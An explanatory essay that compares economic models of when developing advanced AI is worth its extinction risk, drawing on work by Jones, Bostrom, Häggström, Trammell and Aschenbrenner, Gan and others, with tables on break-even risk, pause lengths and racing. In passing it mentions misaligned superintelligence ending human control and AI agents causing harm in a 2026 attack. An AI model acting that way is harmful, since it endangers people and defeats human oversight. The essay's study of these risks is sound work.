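In the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, one reader argues that the model greatly overvalues options that risk extinction because it leaves out the vast future that extinction would prevent. The reader also doubts that the ceiling on wellbeing applies to digital people who could copy and modify themselves.

The model includes future generations but discounts them. Lowering the discount rate answers part of the objection and, under bounded utility, moves the break-even risk towards zero, which supports caution. Digital people make the case for caution less clear. If their lives count and only a world with advanced AI could create them, they add to the prize as well as to the loss from extinction.

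harsimony shows how much this can matter by letting AI change the growth rate of the population. The starting point is Jones's estimate for infinite consumption and longer lives, a break-even risk of about 30%. If AI instead raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and twice as many people are always twice as good, the acceptable risk is 52%. Somewhat faster population growth would justify a risk of 100% or more, which makes no sense.

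To avoid that result, harsimony assumes that each additional person adds less to total welfare than the one before. One version justifies a 36% extinction risk, and a more cautious version justifies 8%. The 36% isn't reliable because the calculation sets today's population to 1 and takes its logarithm, which is zero, so the people alive today add nothing to welfare. The wide range is still informative because it comes from changing how the model values population size while keeping the technology the same.

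### Who chooses, and what the choice leaves out

Leaders of governments and AI companies might make the decision for everyone, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to take existential risks. If so, many people would bear a risk they would have refused. In Growiec and Prettner's model, replacing a planner whose γ is 1.5 with one whose γ is 1 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%. With Jones's value of life, it rises from 16% to 59%.

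Both papers compare building a risky AI with never building it, which leaves out the option of making it safer first. Jones acknowledges this, saying that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling and that calculations like his apply once it can fall no further. He also stresses that he isn't trying to settle whether to shut AI down, and that the answer depends on quantities nobody can measure precisely.

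Gan avoids choosing a γ by never converting risk into consumption. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. A policy of doing safety research first lowers that chance to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Almost any γ would favour the safer policy when the reduction in risk is that large. The choice of γ matters much more when AI is already fairly safe or the next reduction in risk is small.

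## Longer lives and the price of delay

If there is a limit to how much money can improve people's lives, faster growth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Better health can justify a much larger risk, because its benefits are measured in the same units as the loss: an AI that cured heart disease or slowed ageing would add years of life, and extinction would take them away.

Suppose 1% of people die each year and AI cuts this to 0.5%. If running the AI also carries a 0.3% yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying is about 0.8%, which is still lower than the original 1%. This comparison requires no assumption about the value of money.

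### When AI halves mortality

Jones adds health to his model of a one-time risk by assuming AI cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the break-even risks. The column for longer lives alone applies his formula to a case he doesn't report, in which growth stays at 2%.

| γ | 10% growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
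| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from longer lives. That risk is close to 25% because lower mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the present value of a constant annual benefit from 50 years' worth (1/0.02) to about 67 (1/0.015). People could accept a 25% risk of losing those 67 years' worth and still expect 50.

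A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, makes a government with bounded utility more cautious when AI brings only wealth, but much more willing to risk catastrophe when AI also halves mortality. Jones lowers the effective rate to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. If AI also makes consumption infinite, this raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91% for γ = 2, and from 27% to 91% for γ = 3. At those rates, the future is worth about 180 years of benefits without AI and 2,000 with it, so a patient government would accept a high risk of catastrophe for the larger amount.

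Part of this comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. To show that the result doesn't depend on faster growth, he describes a world where the same number of people are born each year and the future isn't discounted at all. Doubling their lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high but well below 91%.

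The result also assumes that mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine halved it 50 years from now, the break-even risk for longer lives alone would drop from 25% to about 16% at the original discount rate, and from 91% to about 22% for the patient government. These figures ignore changes in income. Most of the 91% therefore depends on AI being the only way to get longer lives.

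### From 40 years to 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers much larger health gains. He counts only people alive today and asks when launching superintelligence would give them the most years of life. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007 is about 1,400). If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

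(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

If AI added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also considers better lives. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6% with 1,360 added years and 67% with 20.

Discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. At that rate, 40 more years of life are worth 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only 33, because the later centuries add almost nothing.

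People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan makes it 67% more valuable instead of 100%. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, not 35 times, and the limit without discounting is 93%. The curve probably still overstates how much risk people would accept. Someone who followed it would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining life. Bostrom observes that few people would take that gamble at 50%, and it seems unlikely that many would at 40%.

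### Waiting as a third option

The 97% limit comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with no launch at all, and waiting may be better than either. Suppose the risk is 95% now and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, people can expect 40 more years of life with no launch and 70 with a launch today. If the launch comes after 15.5 years, when the risk has fallen to 19%, they can expect about 790. A risk below 97% therefore doesn't by itself justify launching now.

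Waiting one more year to launch advanced AI gives safety work time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but some people die during that year. Suppose the work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, and people would live an average of 1,400 years after a successful launch. Launching now gives people an average of 0.90 × 1,400, or 1,260 years. If 0.8% of people die during the year, waiting gives 0.992 × 0.91 × 1,400, plus the year itself, or about 1,265 years, which is about five years better. If 2.5% die, waiting gives only about 1,243 years, and launching now is better.

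Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which he gets by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. The actual rate is about 0.8%, based on his figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide. Most of the deaths over the next 40 years are decades away, so a short delay leads to about a third as many deaths as the model implies.

Using the actual death rate changes the answer at risk levels that many experts consider plausible. If safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula favours an immediate launch whenever the risk is below 19%, but with the actual death rate that threshold is about 6%. Someone who accepted the rest of the model and put the risk at 10% should then wait about four years.

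The table shows the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety improves by 10% a year. Every row uses the 2.5% death rate, and each adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
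| Life after AI is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. At a starting risk of 50%, with all years counting equally, the best wait is 9.4 years if safety improves by 10% a year. It falls to 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, because the work is soon done, and to zero if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. (For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the paper prints a wait of 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.)

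Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, or whether it does so at a steady rate. The results depend on this at least as much as on how long people live after a successful launch.

The best date also differs from person to person. Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring death rates down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so a year's delay doesn't increase such a person's chance of dying. In the same model, with safety improving by 10% a year, someone with five years left to live would want an immediate launch at any risk below 65%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

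### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The advice depends on when safety research is most productive. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the research. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five, and 2% a year from then on. An initial risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 1.3 years.

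In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom assumes that progress in safety research slows down at exactly these points, so the lengths of the pauses mostly reflect his guess at its timetable.

The same timetable creates a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. If the risk is now 20%, the best plan in the model is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. Launch would come 3.7 years earlier than with neither the speed-up nor the pause.

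Hurrying is a mistake if the developer then doesn't pause before launch. The five years of earlier work would have cut the risk from 20% to 15.5%, so a developer who skipped both that work and the pause would face the full 20%. Competition could easily prevent the pause. Bostrom thinks a pause has the fewest side effects when a leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months, and many of the pauses he finds best last more than a year.

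A longer pause would need government action or an international agreement, and Bostrom lists many ways these could backfire. They might push the work towards military programmes or less careful developers. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so his calculations can't show whether they outweigh the benefits of pausing.

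### People the calculation leaves out

Bostrom leaves everyone who isn't yet alive out of his analysis. He also sets aside subjects he calls "arcane", such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, doesn't think these warnings are enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that Bostrom has merely worked out what follows from one moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally. The charge has some basis, because Bostrom's paper disclaims policy advice and then offers a slogan that amounts to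 it. Bostrom has since said that the 97% shows only where life expectancy stops rising, not what risk is acceptable, though the heading of his table calls it "Acceptable AI-risk".

Counting future people would change the answer more than anything else Bostrom leaves out. If the long future is what matters, ordinary deaths during the wait make little difference, because new people replace those who die. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model of this kind by Damon Binder. The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk from AI is 10% now and safety improves by 10% a year. The 0.1% in the last row is an illustrative assumption.

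| What waiting costs | Yearly loss | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% or less | None |
| Deaths of existing people, at the actual rate | 0.8% | 6% | 4 years |
| Other threats to humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 22 years |

Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk and all future people count. He has told critics that he wouldn't defend the narrower view as correct, but that it may form part of a more plausible one and is worth studying separately.

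Many existing people want humanity to continue, and that matters even if only existing people count. Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's wellbeing and ignores what they want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Both this and Bostrom's assumption that people would follow his curve are guesses.

Bostrom expects people's concern for others to roughly cancel out, because old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. But a wish for humanity to survive favors waiting, and it has no such counterpart that favors hurrying. In response to critics, he has argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but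 a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether any will exist.

A modest concern for the future would lengthen the delay. Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, they would wait about 20 years to launch instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

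Häggström also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. A calculation of average life expectancy can't replace consent because, like Jones's model, it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. Almost nobody would think a government entitled to kill 97% of its citizens so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

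Another objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence if medical research or more limited AI slowed ageing, so fewer would die during a delay. Bostrom tests this by assuming that the death rate falls to its post-superintelligence level as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone deploys it. In the scenario described above, with a discount rate of 3%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a system with a 50% risk, and from 6.3 years to 18 for one with an 80% risk. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the pauses are about 15 and 34 years.

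He thinks a rapid fall in deaths is unlikely because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. But he doesn't estimate the probability of a breakthrough, so this possibility doesn't affect his main results. It also gives governments an option between hurrying and waiting, which is to spend more on ageing research.

His model also treats extinction as the only form of catastrophe. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher risk of misalignment tolerable. The tolerable risk would be lower if the survivors' lives were worse than death.

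### Irreversible harm and learning

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Jones writes that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if some of the harms are irreversible.

The first section's example shows why. The prize is worth 10 years of income, a catastrophe would cost 100, and the probability of catastrophe is 5%, so going ahead is worth 4.5 years of income. Suppose a two-year study would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous. At a discount rate of 5%, a two-year delay reduces the prize from 10 to 9.1. Society would have a 95% chance of collecting it and would avoid the catastrophe, so waiting would be worth 8.6 years of income.

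The study doesn't have to be very good to justify waiting. If it caught only half of dangerous technologies and never rejected a safe one, waiting would still be worth 6.3. Waiting would be better than going ahead at once as long as the study caught more than about 9% of dangerous technologies. The case for waiting depends largely on extinction being irreversible. If society could undo the harm, it could adopt the technology immediately and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, so there would be much less reason to wait.

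Bostrom finds smaller benefits from learning because the tests in his model are weak. A system with a 20% risk has only a 20% chance of failing each test, so a few tests can't reliably distinguish it from one with a 10% risk. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, and it improves the expected outcome by between 0.06% and 3.6% in his eight scenarios. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because good results lead to earlier launches.

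Houlden applies Jones's model to pauses, counting the growth lost by waiting instead of the lives lost. In this model, AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. It raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by about 0.4% in some other cases.

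Houlden then looked for the best pause length if the risk fell by roughly 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. The best pause was five years in one case, which cut the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which cut it to 0.27%.

In August 2025 Houlden published a correction to these results. The program had sometimes returned a pause length that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones without testing whether a very different length was better still. The corrected program finds that some pause is best in cases where the post's table can suggest that pausing isn't worthwhile. Houlden left the table unchanged, so it isn't reliable evidence against pausing. The correction doesn't affect the six-month results. Both calculations assume that waiting by itself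 makes AI safer, but Houlden points out that a pause would do so only if it came with investment in safety research.

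## Which stake grows faster as capability rises

Accepting one AI system doesn't settle whether to build the next, because a stronger system can change the prize, the probability of catastrophe and the size of the loss. To find out which stake grows faster, a government needs to know how all three depend on capability. With F for capability, the basic sum becomes

expected value = (1 − p(F)) × prize(F) − p(F) × loss(F)

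A step from an old system to a new, stronger one is worth taking if

(1 − new p) × increase in prize > increase in p × (old prize + old loss) + new p × increase in loss

The left side is the extra prize, counted only if people survive to enjoy it. The first term on the right is the added chance of losing what people would have had with the old system. The second term allows for a catastrophe being worse than before, perhaps because people are richer and have more to lose, or because a stronger system could kill everyone rather than only some people.

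This invented example measures the prize and the loss in years of present income.

| Capability | Prize | Probability of catastrophe | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2% | 100 | 7.8 |
| Medium | 20 | 4% | 100 | 15.2 |
| High | 30 | 12% | 110 | 13.2 |

Moving from low to medium capability adds 7.4 years of income, but moving from medium to high subtracts 2. High capability is still worth 13.2 years of income more than no advanced AI, so a government that compared only those two options would approve it and miss the better choice, which is to stop at medium.

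Percentage growth can mislead here because what matters is the absolute increase in the prize and in the expected loss, measured in the same units. If the prize doubles from 10 to 20 while the probability of catastrophe rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, the danger has grown faster in percentage terms, but the step is still well worth taking because the expected value rises from 9.9 to 19.4.

Answering this question requires three curves plotted against capability, but most published estimates are single points. Jones's 10% growth and 1% hazard describe one hypothetical AI. The main AI Impacts question refers to "future AI advances" without specifying how advanced the AI would be. Acemoglu estimated growth from systems that already existed, while most catastrophe estimates are for systems that nobody has built.

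Gan comes closest to plotting how both stakes grow with capability. His scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. By his formulas, the monthly value of AI services to customers rises about ninefold over that period, while the monthly hazard rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20. (At a constant hazard of 1.20, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70%.) The hazard rises this much because each further unit of capability becomes nine times as dangerous and developers are adding capability 28 times as fast by the end. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

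In this scenario the danger clearly grows faster than the services because Gan chose a hazard curve that puts three quarters of the risk in the upper half of the capability range. He says his numbers show what the AI Futures Project's judgements imply and are not estimates.

### The acceptable hazard falls as people grow richer

Economic theory does settle part of the question, which is how much danger people should accept as AI makes them richer. In Jones's simple model, another year of AI is worthwhile if the hazard rate is at most g/v(c), where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. The table gives the highest acceptable hazard for 10% growth.

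| γ | At today's income | Twice as rich | Ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.67% a year | 1.82% | 2.14% |
| 1 (log utility) | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.20% |
| 1.5 | 1.67% | 1.07% | 0.43% |
| 2 | 1.67% | 0.77% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 1.67% | 0.39% | 0.02% |

For γ = 2, the fall comes mostly from the shrinking prize. A year of 10% growth adds 0.1 units of wellbeing at today's income but only 0.01 units when people are ten times as rich. The loss from a catastrophe changes much less, rising from 6 units to 6.9. To justify a hazard of 1% a year at that higher income, AI would have to deliver growth of 69% a year.

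At 10% growth, income doubles in about seven years. If γ is 2, an AI that was only just worth its risk at the start would stay worth it only if its hazard fell by more than half over that time. If the hazard stayed the same, or rose with the AI's capability, the AI would no longer be worth using.

Under log utility, which has no ceiling, the acceptable hazard still falls as income rises, but more slowly. It rises with income only when γ is below 1. Growiec and Prettner include γ = 0.7 in their calculations as a case of low risk aversion, but most estimates from people's ordinary choices are higher.

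By preventing deaths, AI can keep the acceptable hazard above a minimum however rich people become. Suppose AI prevents deaths equal to 0.5% of the population in each year it runs. Each person in Jones's simple model cares only about the total chance of dying, so the acceptable hazard is half a percentage point higher at every income. With γ = 2 and incomes ten times today's, it is 0.64% instead of 0.14%. The increase can't exceed the death rate without AI, so if 1% of people would otherwise die each year, preventing every death would raise the acceptable hazard by only one percentage point.

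Doubling the growth rate also doubles the acceptable hazard. None of this measures how dangerous AI will be. If safety work cuts the real hazard faster than the acceptable hazard falls, AI becomes a better gamble as it improves, even when γ is 2 or 3.

### Could faster growth shorten the danger?

Some economists think growth will eventually lower the real hazard. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even when it raises short-run risk.

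One argument assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard then depends on how dangerous each level is and how long people spend there. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level, so it halves the cumulative hazard. If progress stopped at a level with a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving about 700 years and no chance of surviving forever.

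Speed can save humanity only if some later level of technology is much safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner need a reason to expect one. They find it in people's growing willingness to pay for safety. In their main model,

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, β measures how strongly restraint lowers it, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. By assumption, β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption constant and put all the gains from new technology into safety would become steadily safer.

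In this model, a poor society consumes everything it can, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The same effect lowers the acceptable hazard in Jones's model. Eventually they start giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

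In the simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology advances by 2% a year. The annual hazard is about 0.1% today, peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years and then slowly declines. Humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. Moving technology ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1, which means that utility is bounded. Bounded utility makes extra wealth a poor reason to risk extinction and makes rich societies careful enough to avoid it.

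Growiec and Prettner remove the safety spending and reach a much more pessimistic result. They consider a world in which AI has taken over and fails to respond to the side effects of growth. In one of their curves, hazard = ε × log C, where C is consumption relative to bare subsistence and ε sets how strongly the hazard responds to consumption. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard, so the hazard never stops rising as consumption grows, and eventual extinction is certain.

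The next table applies the same growth rates to both curves. Both start from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's present hazard of about 0.1% a year. Consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence, as Growiec and Prettner's results imply.

| | Danger rises, then falls (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | Danger rises with log consumption (Growiec and Prettner) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth: catastrophe within 100 years | about 14% | 11% |
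| 2% growth: catastrophe ever | 35% | certain, with even odds by about year 450 |
| 30% growth: catastrophe within 100 years | at most 3% | 23% |
| 30% growth: catastrophe ever | at most 3% | certain, with even odds by about year 180 |

At 2% growth, the two curves predict similar risks for the next century, with slightly higher risk on the supposedly safer one. A century of data would hardly be enough to distinguish them. The curves differ in whether people respond to the danger by spending more on safety, and at 30% growth this leads to opposite conclusions about faster growth. On the first curve, it gets society through the dangerous period sooner, while on the second it only makes the world more dangerous.

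Growiec and Prettner's other curve has the hazard rise with consumption towards a maximum, m̄:

hazard = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

They set ζ, which controls how quickly the hazard approaches its maximum, at 0.00005. With consumption at 47,000 times subsistence, the hazard starts at about 90% of its maximum and reaches 99% when consumption doubles. The hazard is therefore nearly constant, so their results for the capped curve are of little use for judging a danger that builds up as AI improves.

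### When speed itself is dangerous

Much of the worry about AI concerns building a stronger system, not how long people live with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and it corresponds to the hazard that Gan attaches to each step in capability. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (a different quantity from the ζ in the capped curve). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed for the same progress, so with safety policy unchanged, the cumulative transition hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

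If ζ is 1, each new technology adds a fixed risk, like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, so developing technologies faster doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried developers skip tests or several new systems interact, doubling the speed of development doubles the total risk.

The best speed then balances the two kinds of danger. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's speed, a certain stretch of progress carries a 4% risk from the time it takes and a 1% risk from the steps themselves, for a total of about 5%. At twice the speed, each risk is 2%, and the total falls to about 4%. At four times the speed, the risk from time is 1% and the risk from the steps is 4%, so the total is back to about 5%.

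In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) takes this as a warning that time itself becomes dangerous once any risk exists, which goes too far as a guide to AI. In the passage it quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that growth can be too fast as well as too slow. The risk-minimising rate could be positive and still be much slower than the rate AI companies would choose.

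Their result also requires safety to keep up with everything else. They give a counterexample in which safety tools improve on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology can advance faster or slower. Humanity can survive forever if the technology level grows more slowly than linearly over time, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows faster. The counterexample may describe AI better than their main model does, since a company can put most of its computing power into stronger systems and little into safety.

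Gan's scenario works in a similar way, because safety research produces knowledge month by month. He considers a 12-month pause at the start, when the hazard from existing systems is still very low. The extra year of waiting adds less than two percentage points of risk, but the research done in that year reduces every later hazard by 64%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 40%. (The 40% isn't independent evidence that pauses work. It is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a regime of government risk caps, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match it.)

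*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same kind of model to agreements that restrain AI. A pause removes the danger from building stronger systems, while the danger from existing ones continues but falls as researchers learn. Quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes this learning only 1.5 times as fast.

Developers might also reduce the danger without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a case in which they take extra computing power for safety from customers and leave research on stronger systems untouched. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%. Customers lose about two months' worth of AI services. If safety research is anywhere near that productive, the danger at a given level of capability depends heavily on how developers use their computing power, so there is no single hazard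 curve.

So the case for speed is strongest if the present is already dangerous and wealth makes people careful, while the case for slowing down is strongest if today's systems are fairly safe, the next ones are not, and researchers can use the time well. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, getting through the dangerous period faster lowers the total risk however high the risk peaks, so a high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument for speed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument may break down if the peak is high and risk is still low. The low starting point does matter if people can use the time before risk rises to lower the peak, which the commenter also suggests.

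Evidence that societies become more careful as they grow richer is mixed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says this prediction appears consistent with data. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the real effort because it omits the cost of regulation and of work that mainly targets smaller disasters.

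### Rivalry can raise the private prize

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner chooses safety spending for the whole world. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that this treats policy as a collective decision about consumption and danger. Rival states may keep spending on dangerous technology to stay ahead of each other, however rich they become, and the hazard would then never start to fall.

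AI could make this worse by raising the value of a lead as capability improves. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. Suppose the lead is six months, strength is proportional to AI capability, and the chance of winning follows the contest function from the section on military advantage with r = 1. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead gives an advantage of 1.4 to 1 and a 59% chance of winning. If capability doubles every two months, the same lead gives an advantage of 8 to 1 and an 89% chance of winning.

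In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for the first year and then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. A three-month lead would therefore mean little at the beginning but amount to half the range at the end. A government that expected this would see more reason to race just as the danger was rising fastest.

But a lead is valuable only if the leader controls the system. If the chance of keeping control fell from 95% to 50% as AI improved, the leader's chance of both winning and staying in control would fall from 56% to 44%, despite the larger advantage. Fast copying would also make a lead less valuable. If a rival could steal each new model within a month, the 8-to-1 advantage would shrink to about 1.4 to 1.

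A lead in AI can become more valuable to a state without increasing the prize for the world as a whole, because one state's gain from leading is largely another's loss. Rivalry can therefore make each state act as if the prize were growing faster than the danger, even when the danger is growing faster for the world as a whole.

Companies face similar pressures. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the firms' existing resources are above or below a cutoff.

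### What has happened since 2023

Total factor productivity, the broadest measure of the prize, has moved least. It is growing by about 1% a year in the United States, so AI is unlikely to have had a large effect on it yet. Adoption has risen faster. The share of firms that reported using AI in the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025.

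AI companies' revenue has risen faster still. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion that August. But revenue reflects only part of these companies' activity. Gan cites one leading AI company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that spending goes towards future models that have no revenue yet.

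Models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities have also risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that these models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. Developers promise stronger precautions when a model's dangerous abilities reach thresholds they have set. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

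In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents caused real harm outside a test. But we can't reliably estimate a hazard rate from one incident, and this one did far less harm than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

Anthropic's revenue and the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks both rose about fivefold, but this doesn't mean that the prize and the danger grew equally. Revenue is an imperfect measure of the prize because some of it replaces spending on other products, and some customers would have paid far more. To turn a success rate on tests into a probability of catastrophe, we would also need to know how often people or AI systems would attempt a serious attack, how well defenders could use the same models, and how often a successful attack would lead to mass deaths.

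Nobody knows these quantities well enough to say which stake grows faster. If the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe that kills all Americans was 0.01% before the rise in cyber skills, it might now be 0.011% or 0.05%. At $10 million per life, the added expected cost is $34 billion a year in the first case and about $1.4 trillion in the second. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth would add about $87 billion to American output in its first year. The same test results are therefore consistent with an added expected cost of less than half that extra output or more than 15 times it.

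The series also differ in timing. Evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, while its benefits appear in productivity statistics only after firms have reorganised their work around it, which may take years. This makes danger appear to grow first even if the two eventually grow at the same rate. In addition, once models complete every task in a test, their success rate stops rising even if their abilities keep improving.

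Thresholds are even harder to use as a measure of growth. They rank abilities but don't measure how much more dangerous one level is than another. Developers write the thresholds themselves and can revise them. A developer may also act on a threshold as a precaution, as Anthropic did, before it knows whether a model has the relevant ability.

### Asking about growth and risk together

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking the same people to forecast growth and catastrophe at the same levels of capability. No published survey appears to have done this in a way that produces all three curves. The nearest substitute is to combine Karger's growth survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on catastrophic risk.

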